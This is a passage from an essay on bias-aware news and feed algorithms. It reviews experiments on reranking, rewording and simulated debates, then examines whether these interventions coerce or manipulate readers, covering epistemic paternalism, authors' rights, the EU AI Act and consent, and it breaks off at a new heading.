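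| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | No | −0.042 |

None of the five is quite a bias-aware system, because none of them checks whether a person's reading is one-sided and then tries to counter it. Add News comes closest to what people usually imagine, but it gives everyone much the same mixture. It draws a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, and these posts make up at most 15 percent of what a person sees. If the immigration reader got that mixture, fewer than four in every hundred posts she saw would be ones it added from outlets on the other side. She might get even fewer, because the algorithm picks news that resembles what is already in her feed and doesn't check that the result is balanced.

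The other successful algorithm added nothing to the list. It sorted posts by tone, moving a typical post by about 30 percent of the length of the list, or fifteen places in a list of fifty. A furious post about immigrants and a furious post about the people who want to keep them out would both move down. Its effect was about as large as that of Add News, so readers may dislike their opponents slightly less because they see less abuse, rather than because they have met new arguments. The data are not enough to tell, because the difference between the two reordering algorithms was not itself statistically significant.

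Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than one with an ordinary feed about 50.8 percent of the time. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. They felt a little warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, which isn't obviously a benefit.

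The pooled result passed the usual 5 percent threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and with ten chances a false positive is fairly likely. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although dropout was similar in all the groups. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, which supports a real effect. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everybody, because theirs could not reach people's phones, where most social media use happens, and because politicians and journalists might write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it. That is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

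The researchers logged 196 million items, so they know in great detail what they showed people, but they know less about what people read. The extension recorded which posts appeared on the screen and how long the page was active. Time on each site changed by less than half a minute a day (down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X). In each survey, the researchers tested beliefs by listing five recent headlines, two of which they had altered to make them false, and asking which were true. No algorithm made people significantly better at identifying the true headlines, including the one that had been adding news to their feeds for months. The researchers also found no effect on empathy with the other party or on support for political violence.

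Three earlier experiments help separate the effects of opposing content from the other effects of an algorithm. In a study published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. This resembles the switch, one of the five designs, because people had to choose to follow the outlets. Levy found that the subscriptions slightly reduced hostility towards the other party but had no detectable effect on political opinions.

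During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta tried something closer to silent reranking. They cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on polarization or any of the other attitudes they tested.

In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for ten days. Like the reordering algorithms, the extension sorted posts by how they treated opponents rather than by which side they supported.

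| Experiment | Change to the feed | Fall in the gap between the parties, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Opposing news outlets that people agreed to follow | 0.96 |
| Meta and academics | Less content from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five algorithms, pooled | 1.5 |

The figures for Levy and for Piccardi and colleagues come from Stray and colleagues' comparison of the experiments. The differences between the rows are too small, and the methods too varied, to show that removing hostility works better than adding opposing views. But they also don't support the opposite assumption, that adding opposing views works better, which most proposals for bias-aware systems depend on. A site that wants its readers to get along better could start by demoting insults, since it can do that without inferring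 anyone's leaning.

### Rewording

Rewording, unlike everything above, alters the articles themselves. Vigil, the browser extension by Kang and colleagues, works through a list of fourteen kinds of phrasing that exploit a mental shortcut. The researchers made the list by matching each technique in a catalogue of propaganda techniques to a bias. For example, they matched loaded language to the habit of judging by gut feeling, and repetition to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe what one has heard many times.

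The software can search the text for set words and phrases, which takes less than a thousandth of a second, or use a language model, which is slower but identifies the exact words at fault, the bias they play on and how serious the problem is. The rewrite is meant to keep the meaning but remove the pressure. The reader can also ask for alternative wordings or hide the post.

The detector makes many mistakes. On 75 news articles that people had annotated for propaganda techniques, about 37 percent of the techniques it reported were not among those the annotators had found in that article. Its reported overall score implies that it also missed more than half of those the annotators had found. These errors matter little when the reader sees the original first and decides what to do about it, but in automatic mode the extension can rewrite a harmless sentence before she has seen it.

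It is also unclear whether a rewrite can keep the meaning. In the earlier example, "a heartless crackdown on desperate families" became "tighter border checks". The new version omits the factual claim that the families are desperate, which the journalist may have spent weeks investigating, and the claim that the policy is cruel, which may be the point of the article. Kang and colleagues describe the new text as "semantically equivalent", but say they know of no benchmark for testing whether rewrites are any good.

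Unlike Vigil, silent rewording would tone down only one side's articles and leave the other side's persuasive language intact. No experiment has tested either version on readers. Kang and colleagues list studies of what people read and believe as future work, so the evidence on rewording so far covers only what appears on the screen.

### Simulated debates

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a website that replaces articles with a simulated debate. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, plays several speakers with different professions. The reader enters a question, such as whether schools should ban TikTok, and the software suggests speakers, whom she can edit, replace or delete. In each round, every speaker gives an argument of up to 200 words that takes account of what the others have said.

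The researchers compared the website with ArgumentSearch, a search engine that displays arguments for and against a proposal in two columns. Forty people at a university used both, with four topics on each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The eye-tracking data is unusually direct evidence of reading, because people can click on a text without reading it.

The debate did no better than the two columns. On average, people gave opposing arguments 54 percent of their attention in the columns and 52 percent in the debate, which is not a significant difference. To measure changes in belief, the researchers multiplied each person's change of position by how confident they were. The average scores, 0.47 for the columns and 0.40 for the debate, did not differ significantly either. The median was zero for both, so the typical participant did not change position. Every participant received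 an intervention, so we can't tell whether the small average shift came from reading the arguments or would have happened anyway.

The attention figures also favour the debate more than they appear to. On average, participants picked about one fewer opposing speaker than agreeing speakers. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the attention each side received by its number of speakers. If someone chose three agreeing speakers and two opposing ones, a corrected figure of 52 percent for the opposing side would mean that only about 42 percent of her actual attention went to that side. The researchers also excluded every trial in which a person looked at only one side, because the columns always displayed both sides and the comparison would otherwise have been uneven. But those trials had the most selective exposure, which the debate was supposed to reduce.

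People who chose more opposing speakers tended to change their minds more, with a correlation of 0.38. Hearing the other side may have persuaded them, or people who were already wavering may just have been more curious about it. Shi and colleagues think participants used their freedom to choose speakers to avoid unwelcome views. A designer could fix this by taking the choice away, but that would make the website more like the gate. A newer model might also argue better than GPT-4 did, but that wouldn't help readers who had deleted the opposing speakers.

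### How large is the benefit?

The size of the effect depends on the outcome measured. Hiding search results reduced the share of clicks on agreeable results by 19 to 24 percentage points, which is a large effect, but clicks are not the goal. Changes to social media feeds have either had no effect on the gap in people's warmth toward the parties or narrowed it by one or two points on a 100-point scale. No experiment described here found that an intervention improved people's knowledge or changed their opinions on an issue.

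One or two points is less than other methods achieve. Stray and colleagues cite a review of attempts to reduce hostility between American parties, most of them one-off exercises, in which the average improvement was 5.4 points. The reviewers doubted that such gains last or that anyone could deliver them to a whole country. A ranking algorithm can run indefinitely and reach every user at once, and the 1.5-point improvement in the feed experiment held up over several months. Hostility has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so that improvement would undo about two and a half years of growth. This could be worthwhile for a platform with a hundred million users, though the change is too small for the immigration reader to notice.

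This affects how a site can justify intervening. It could reasonably claim that changing everyone's feed may make the public slightly less hostile, though the most promising ways of doing so don't involve countering anyone's views. It has much less basis for telling a particular reader that it is interfering for her own good, to make her beliefs more accurate. Epistemic paternalism depends on that second claim, and the experiments that tested knowledge or opinions have so far produced no evidence for it.

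The experiments may have measured the wrong benefit. A woman who reads a good case for lower immigration and still wants more immigration may now understand what her opponents are worried about or have found a weak point in her own argument, but an opinion survey would record no change. Rieger came closer to measuring this in a debate experiment by asking people to recall the arguments against their own view, and researchers could easily add the same question to a study of real news readers.

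## Is it coercion to show people views they did not ask for?

Countering readers' views has brought small benefits so far, which would hardly justify coercion, so it matters whether the practice is coercive. In everyday speech, people use "coercion" for almost any unwelcome pressure, including advertising and the expectations of friends. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, and have argued about its limits since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an essay that most later accounts either build on or reject.

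### Threats, offers and baselines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies Nozick's definition to six conditions. P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P wants to keep Q from doing something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim implies that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive to her than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
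5. Q doesn't do it.
6. Part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

A mugger who demands "your money or your life" meets all six conditions if the victim hands over his wallet. The mugger wants to prevent the victim from keeping it.

A travel agent comes close to meeting these conditions too. She wants to keep a customer from walking out with his money, and she tells him that if he does, he will get no holiday, but nobody thinks she coerces him. The usual explanation is that the mugger makes a threat and the travel agent makes an offer. To tell a threat from an offer, we compare the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, which is how things would normally go. A man who keeps his wallet normally comes to no harm, so the mugger's proposal makes him worse off. The travel agent's proposal doesn't make her customer worse off, because people who don't pay for a holiday normally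 don't get one.

But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is clearly the better description. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer.

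Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point today, used what ought to happen as his baseline. To be coercive, a proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he thought several baselines could be useful, depending on what is at issue.

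### Trying the five designs

Of the five designs, only the gate presents the immigration reader with a conditional proposal. The site tells her that she can't read the article she clicked on unless she opens an argument for lower immigration. If she opens the argument so that she can read the article, all six of Nozick's conditions for coercion hold. If she closes the page instead, the site has not coerced her, because Nozick does not count a failed attempt as coercion.

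Whether the gate is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what a reader had before, the gate looks like a threat to someone who already uses the site when it is introduced, because it leaves her worse off. The same gate looks like an offer to someone who joins a year later and has never known the site without it. Wertheimer's baseline avoids this oddity because it depends on what the site owes its readers. The gate takes away something a reader is entitled to if she has paid for unlimited access, but on a free site it is more like an advertisement she has to watch before a video.

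Even if she has paid, the second part of Wertheimer's test isn't met, because she can read another newspaper, or open the opposing piece and close it after a second. To leave her no reasonable choice, the site would have to hold back something she needs. If a government put the gate in front of its visa rules, and a refugee she was helping had to apply by Friday, she would have to open whatever it told her to. It wouldn't matter that the demand was small, since a mugger who threatened to break your arm unless you read a five-minute pamphlet would still be coercing you.

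The switch does nothing until the reader turns it on, so it involves no proposal from the site. If she scrolls past the visible label, nothing happens to her. Silent reranking and silent rewording can't be coercion on Nozick's account or Wertheimer's, because they involve no message to her and therefore no threat.

Some philosophers define coercion differently. Harry Frankfurt thought a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not she thinks giving in is reasonable, and a blocked news article is very unlikely to do that. J. R. Lucas had a much broader view. He counted force as coercion, and he thought someone is using force against a man if something is happening in his surroundings that he doesn't want and can't prevent. Taken literally, this would cover silent rewording, at least for a reader who would object to it, since nothing she does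 on the site will bring back the original. But it would also cover a neighbour's loud party, so it is too broad to be much help.

### Feeling coerced

The perceived coercion that Krämer and colleagues worried about is a feeling, and it does not always match actual coercion. In the 1990s, researchers on the MacArthur coercion study asked psychiatric patients how much choice and control they had over going into hospital. Some patients who had been admitted voluntarily felt coerced, and some who had been legally committed did not. Patients tended to feel less coerced if they thought staff had listened to them and treated them fairly. A news site might similarly make readers feel less coerced by politely explaining its gate, even though the gate would be just as hard to get past.

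A few philosophers define coercion partly by the victim's feelings. Joel Feinberg measured it by how much pressure a threat puts on its recipient, given her own fears and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, a threat to pat someone on the back could coerce him if he were terrified of it. A reader who can't bear to see an argument for lower immigration might also count as coerced by a gate that her neighbour clicks through without distress. Jan-Willem van der Rijt goes further and requires the victim to feel wronged.

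Under both views, a person can feel forced without being coerced. Feinberg also required a threat from someone who had taken control of the victim's options. So if the immigration reader feels forced by a labelled article that she is free to ignore, the site has not coerced her, though it may still have to consider how she feels.

### Manipulation

Manipulation describes the two silent designs better than coercion does, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure too weak to be coercion.

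Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold a version of the first view, on which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They think manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that manipulation is more worrying when it targets a particular person's weaknesses. Silent reranking does all of this. To counter one bias, it exploits another, people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top, and the site uses its record of her politics to choose what to put there.

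Readers may know that software orders their feeds and still not know why a particular article is at the top. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar problem when he asked whether a government must explain the psychology behind the frightening pictures on cigarette packets to avoid manipulating smokers. Susser and his co-authors think not, because people get by on reliable assumptions about why things are there, and a smoker can guess who ordered the picture and why. But the immigration reader won't guess that the top article is there because it disagrees with her, since she will assume that an editor thought it was important or that the software predicted she would like it.

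Trickery accounts give a less clear answer. In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and attention should go to what is relevant. An influencer manipulates someone only if she thinks she is leading the person away from these ideals. A designer who believes that this reader pays too little attention to the case for lower immigration is trying to bring the reader closer to these ideals, so silent reranking may not be manipulation on this account. It would be if the designer also wanted the reader to mistake the new order for the editors' judgement of what matters. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, on which reranking is manipulative despite good intentions if the promoted article didn't deserve the reader's attention.

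*Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account but grants that it explains many familiar cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk instead argues that manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to them. On this account, a site would be manipulative if it tuned its software to raise the share of clicks on opposing articles and never checked whether the articles were any good. A visible label wouldn't fix that, because the fault is in how the site chose the articles.

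Silently rewording a journalist's work is manipulation on both the hidden-influence and the trickery accounts, because the site deliberately misleads the reader into thinking she is reading the journalist's own words.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treated pressure that falls short of coercion as a form of manipulation. One of their examples is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. The gate also puts pressure on the reader, but it does so openly, so Susser and his co-authors would not call it manipulation.

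| Design | Coercion (Wertheimer) | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | No | No |
| Visible label | No | No | No | Only if the wording shames her |
| Silent reranking | No | Yes | Only if the designer wants her to misread the order | No |
| Silent rewording | No | Yes | Yes | No |
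| Gate | Only if she needs the article | No | No | Yes |

Designers often prefer to call such interventions nudges. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word for changes in how a choice is presented that steer people predictably without removing options or altering incentives much. The visible label and silent reranking fit this definition. The gate doesn't, because it makes reaching the article take more effort, and neither does silent rewording, because it removes the original. A nudge isn't necessarily harmless, though, and philosophers disagree about which nudges manipulate people.

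Rational persuasion, which means giving someone reasons she can weigh for herself, is the least controversial kind of influence. The article on lower immigration may well offer such reasons, but moving it to the top of the page gives the reader no reason to believe it. The visible label gives her a relevant fact, that most of what she has read on the subject supports the opposite view, and she can decide whether that matters.

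### The argument that imposing diversity wrongs the reader

A site can wrong a reader without coercing or manipulating her. The argument that it does so by imposing diverse views on her goes roughly like this:

1. An adult has the authority to decide which arguments to spend her time on.
2. A site overrides this authority if it judges her reading to be one-sided and pushes opposing articles at her without asking.
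3. Overriding someone's authority over her own affairs wrongs her, even if it does her good, unless there is a strong enough justification.
4. The benefits of countering her views are not a strong enough justification.
5. Therefore the site wrongs her.

Newspapers have always printed columns that some of their subscribers hate, and an editor who does so wrongs nobody. So the argument can't rest on a right never to see views one did not ask for. The site's owners also have some authority over their own front page. But the software does something new when it assesses a particular reader and changes her page to correct her. If that is what wrongs her, the objection would not apply to a site that showed everyone the same varied front page.

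People have long claimed that helping someone can wrong her. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill held that a man's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him, though it is a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him". Most people also think manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. Debate over whether helpful nudges are manipulative would be unnecessary if only harm mattered.

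Step 4 is easier to deny if the site appeals to the small benefit to the public, as a city does when it imposes a detour, than if it appeals to the reader's own good. Defenders of these systems mostly dispute step 2 instead, with three replies.

### "Every feed has an order"

One reply is that a site doesn't interfere with a reader by choosing one order of articles over another, because no order is neutral. Some article has to be at the top, and if the site didn't choose it to counter her views, it would choose it to keep her clicking or because it was the newest. Defenders of nudges make the same argument about cafeteria managers, who have to put something at eye level, and about doctors, who have to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate.

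Every feed has an order, but that doesn't justify every reason for choosing one. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain why. Jones is on a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival on purpose.

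The reply does show that the reader has no right to the order that gets the most clicks from her, so she can't complain merely because the site abandoned it. Anyone who calls silent reranking manipulation because it is hidden, personalized and dependent on lazy clicking also has to explain why ordinary engagement ranking is any better, since it has the same three features and its purpose is to make money. That may be a good reason to object to both.

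The reply that no order is neutral is most convincing when the articles are nearly tied. If two articles are equally new and important, and the site uses a reader's history to decide which goes first, she loses almost nothing. She loses more if the site moves an article from 45th place to first, because by its usual standards 44 other articles deserved that place more. The only explanation for such a move is that the site wanted to change what she thinks about, and the lack of a neutral order doesn't show that she should put up with that.

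### "Opposing views only give her more reasons"

According to this reply, the site can't be overriding her judgement, because it gives her more to judge with. She can read the article arguing for lower immigration and reject its argument. Mill would approve, since he allowed people to reason with each other as much as they liked.

The argument that opposing views give a reader more reasons works best for the visible label. It works less well for silent reranking, because her time is limited. If she reads ten articles a day and the site moves three opposing ones into the top ten, three others drop out. She gets different reasons, not more, and doesn't know which ones she missed. Silent rewording can remove reasons, as when it deletes the claim that the families at the border are desperate. She also gains no new reason if she already knows the opposing argument from her printed newspaper.

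Offering someone reasons can also be disrespectful. In 2014 the philosopher George Tsai argued that rational persuasion can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of the other person's ability to find or weigh the evidence and intrudes before she has had the chance to do so. A husband who keeps sending his wife articles about a decision that is hers to make may be right about every fact, and she may still resent the implication that she can't work it out herself. The wording of the visible label has some of the same implication, though a label that said only "Another view" would have less of it.

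Tsai's point is more a reason to apologise than to ban anything. Friends, teachers and newspapers all sometimes offer views nobody asked for, and most people forgive them. But a friend usually stops when asked. If a reader has made it clear that she wants no more opposing articles and the site keeps sending them, it is going too far in trying to influence her, even if every article is accurate and clearly labelled.

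### "She can leave"

Nobody has to use a particular news site. If she dislikes its methods she can go elsewhere, and if she stays, the site has some reason to think she doesn't mind much. This is a good reply when she knows what the site is doing. It fails for both silent designs, because she can't leave over something she hasn't noticed. (Whether staying amounts to consent is a harder question.)

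It is also weaker on a dominant platform. Suppose the immigration reader runs a small refugee charity and organises its volunteers through a group on the only social network they all use. If the network puts up a gate, she has to open an opposing article before she can read the group's messages. She could leave, but to keep the group together, its 200 volunteers would have to leave with her.

David Zimmerman's account of coercion was designed for cases like this. He imagined a destitute person on an island and an employer who offers her work for a pittance. Zimmerman thought the offer was coercive if the employer had been preventing anyone from building a boat, because it should be compared with the life she could have had without that interference. On this view, whether the network's gate is close to coercion depends on why the charity can't leave. It is if the network stops people from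 taking their contacts and messages with them, but not if the charity is held there only by everyone else's presence, though the network may still be exploiting its position.

Joan McGregor thought the origin of the power didn't matter. For her, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and its own ability to influence whether that party suffers a serious evil, such as the loss of health or security. The charity depends on the network, but losing a message group is not a serious evil for most people. McGregor's account would therefore cover only a few users, such as someone whose livelihood depends on the platform.

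By Wertheimer's test, the gate is now much closer to coercion than it was on the news site. She may well have no reasonable choice but to open the article. It is less clear that she is entitled to read the messages without opening it, but that is easy to argue, since the volunteers wrote them to her and the network only delivers them.

None of this applies to a dominant platform that only adds a labelled article to her feed, because she can scroll past it without leaving. A platform can also let people opt out of the intervention without leaving. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. In that version, a platform couldn't rerank posts to counter her political views, because it couldn't use a profile of those views.

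### Epistemic paternalism

Some philosophers accept that such interventions override people's choices but defend some of them anyway. In 1991 Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with a person's access to information, without asking her, to make her beliefs more accurate. His main example was the courtroom, where judges keep some evidence from juries, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. He thought this kind of control could be justified, depending partly on how competent the people in control are and how the audience would otherwise reason.

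Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave the idea its fullest defence in a 2013 book. He argues that biased people tend to underestimate their bias, so they won't bother with voluntary remedies. If he is right, the people who turn on the switch will mostly be the ones who need it least. He considers an interference justified if it meets two conditions. Other relevant reasons, such as moral ones, must not count against it, and the evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will improve some people's beliefs or understanding without making anyone's worse.

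No bias-aware system meets the second condition yet. Experiments on these interventions have not found improvements in knowledge. Some readers would probably end up worse off, such as those whose politics the software gets wrong. The Republicans whose views hardened in Christopher Bail's Twitter experiment may also have been left worse off, if their new opinions were less well founded.

The courtroom comparison also makes these systems seem easier to justify than they are. Rules of evidence are public, apply to every juror regardless of politics, and protect a defendant who could go to prison if the jury gets it wrong. None of this is true of a site that secretly reranks one reader's news. Its defenders could answer that the reader votes, so her errors affect other people too. But then they would be interfering for other people's good rather than hers, and they would have to show that the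 system makes her vote better informed.

It is also hard to say what would make a belief about a question of value truer. If a reader thinks her country has a duty to admit refugees, an article arguing against that duty may give her something to think about, but nobody can measure whether her belief is truer after reading it.

Emma Bullock raised a more general problem for epistemic paternalism in 2018. If a defender claims that better beliefs are valuable because they make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and faces the ordinary objections. If better beliefs are said to be valuable in themselves, it is hard to see why that value is enough to justify interfering with someone who would rather be left alone. The second defence looks particularly weak for a news site, because few people would accept having their reading secretly rearranged just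 to give them a few more true beliefs about subjects that make no difference to them.

### Changing an author's words

Silently rewording a post affects its writer as well as its reader. In *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading* (Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues, 2025), 42 people ranked, recalled and judged short opinionated posts. Their own views had more influence on which posts they wanted to read, and how they judged them, when they thought a post took a strong stance. The researchers therefore suggest that platforms could use language models to soften such posts. They concede that people may see this as "a form of censorship and benevolent paternalism", and that writers might change what they produce to avoid having it demoted.

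To address this, they propose letting each user choose between the original and the filtered version. That would answer the reader's complaint, but not the author's. In the filtered version, the journalist who wrote of "a heartless crackdown" would still have "tighter border checks" under her name, which is close to what the government might say. Unlike deleting her article, which would silence her, this makes her appear to have said something she may not believe.

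Editors also rewrite journalists' work, sometimes heavily, but a journalist can usually see the edits before or after publication, and every reader gets the same text. With silent rewording, two people could argue about her article without realising they had read different versions, and she would not know which version her critics were angry about.

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors a right to object to changes that would damage their honour or reputation. Countries differ in how far they enforce this right, and the United States gives journalists little protection. The European Court of Human Rights has held that freedom of expression protects how people express ideas as well as the ideas themselves. That protection is mainly against governments, so it would matter much more if a government ordered platforms to soften political posts than if a platform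 did it on its own.

A tool like Vigil largely avoids the problem because it rewords text openly, so the reader knows the new words aren't the author's, as she would with a translation or summary.

### Freedom of opinion

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, includes a right "to hold opinions without interference". Governments may restrict freedom of expression under some conditions, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 2011 that they may never restrict the right to hold opinions. It also said the treaty prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding or not holding an opinion.

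The right has no exceptions, so anything that counts as interference violates it. If showing someone an unwelcome argument counted, the treaty would forbid election campaigns. Coercion clearly counts, and covert influence might. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, wrote in a 2018 report on AI that it raises new questions about which kinds of coercion or inducement interfere with forming an opinion. If covert influence counts, a state broadcaster that secretly reworded articles to shift its viewers' politics could be violating the right, and reducing polarization would not be a defense. Adding a visible label would be allowed under almost any reading of the right.

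The treaty binds governments, so a private news site can't violate it directly. The European Convention on Human Rights explicitly protects the holding of opinions from interference "by public authority". The UN has asked companies to respect human rights, but its principles are not law. But if a government required platforms to counter each user's politics, the government itself would be interfering.

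### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act does apply to private companies. Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, and according to Pingen (2025), the fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover. For the ban to apply:

1. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
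2. Their objective or effect must be to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People must take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

All the conditions have to hold (Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are not binding (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Prohibited AI practices*), so courts could disagree with them.

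The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone, and the words "or effect" in the second condition suggest the same. So a site that silently rewords articles to broaden its readers' minds could easily meet the first condition, since it deceives them about who wrote the words. It could meet the second and third if, for example, the rewording led people to sign a petition they would have refused to sign after reading the originals.

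The visible label should be safe. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which presents arguments or information while explaining what the system is for and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission also accepts that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. Openly using a reader's profile to recommend an opposing article is therefore unlikely to break this rule, though data protection law may still restrict profiling of people's political views.

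Silent reranking is a less certain case. The site conceals its purpose in reranking, but it shows her only real articles and hides none. A court might decide that this doesn't appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, particularly if the added articles are accurate.

Software that shows people political news will usually fall outside the ban because of the last condition. The Commission excludes systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and the Act's preamble gives damage to health or finances as the main examples. Reading an unwelcome article about immigration damages neither, and changing one's mind about immigration isn't a harm. It is unclear whether a court would count the harm that secretly shifting thousands of votes arguably does to a democracy, because the Act refers to harm to persons and groups.

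A related ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers only systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Confirmation bias is not on the list. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Act also doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for real-world tests. A university could study silent rewording on volunteers in a laboratory, but a news site that tried it on its own readers couldn't rely on this exemption.

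On medical subjects, a well-meant system could plausibly meet every condition. Suppose a woman with breast cancer reads only articles in favour of chemotherapy, and the software flags her as avoiding the other side. Without telling her, it moves up stories by people who refused treatment and tones down the warnings in the articles she agrees with. If she then stops treatment, the site has deceived her into a decision that she would not otherwise have made and that could kill her. Even if its owners only wanted her to hear both sides, that would not excuse them.

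## What would count as a reader's consent?

Much of what might be wrong with countering a reader's views would be acceptable if she had agreed to it. The husband who keeps sending his wife articles about her decision stops being a nuisance if she asked him to look for them. But agreement gives permission only under certain conditions, and medical ethics, research ethics and data protection law have settled on roughly the same four:

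1. Informed. She understands what she is agreeing to. (How much the site has to tell her is a large question of its own.)
2. Voluntary. She can refuse without losing something she needs.
3. Specific. Her agreement covers a particular act for a particular purpose, and nothing else.
4. Revocable. She can change her mind.

Sites find it easiest to get around the requirement that consent be specific. The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that someone who agrees to a thing under one description hasn't agreed to it under every other true description. A reader who agrees to "a more varied front page" may be horrified to learn that this means "software that keeps a record of my politics", even if both phrases describe the same feature.

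### Three separate permissions

A bias-aware system can sense a reader, infer her opinions and change what she reads. Each needs its own permission, because a reasonable person could accept one and refuse another.

Someone with a virtual reality headset might let it track her eyes so that it can sharpen the picture where she is looking. She has agreed to eye tracking for that purpose, but not to a news app using the same data to infer her reactions to articles on immigration. In their proposal for a larger study, Krämer and colleagues warn that eye tracking and EEG can reveal political preferences, leading to privacy violations "whose scope can be hardly understood by users". If they are right, even a signed form may not be enough, because the person signing doesn't know what her data can reveal. The detectors tested so far do barely better than chance, but she can't know what a better one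 will infer from the same recording in five years.

When a site infers something about a reader, it creates information she never gave it. She may be glad that it remembers which articles she has finished but still object if it concludes from them that she is left-wing.

A reader may also want a site to challenge her views without wanting it to profile her. van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) list political leaning among the data researchers would need to build news recommenders that offer diverse perspectives. They add that privacy may sometimes outweigh diversity, for instance when promoting diversity means collecting detailed records of what marginalised groups read. A site can avoid much of this conflict by asking her what she thinks about immigration, since she then decides what to disclose.

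### Small print, and Facebook's experiment

The easiest way to get readers' permission is to ask for it in the terms of service, which hardly anyone reads. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. Nearly all of them missed the clause, and most agreed to the terms.

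In a 2014 paper, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University wrote that users had given informed consent to an experiment by accepting Facebook's data use policy. For one week in January 2012, the researchers had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Software left some posts with positive words out of some feeds and some posts with negative words out of others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, which the researchers called emotional contagion.

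The policy in force that January did not mention research, and Facebook added a mention of it four months later. The journal published an expression of concern about consent and people's inability to opt out. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Facebook later admitted it had conducted the study in the wrong way.

Adding the word "research" earlier would not have helped much, because nobody who read it would have guessed that the company might try to lower their mood for a week to see what they wrote. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment on other grounds. Facebook already filtered everyone's feed every day without asking them or finding out how it affected them, and she thought it odd to object only when someone measured the effect. She has a point about the inconsistency, but people could also resolve it by objecting to the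 daily filtering. A news site that silently reranks articles to broaden its readers' minds isn't excused just because it isn't running an experiment.

### Opting out, opting in and asking every time

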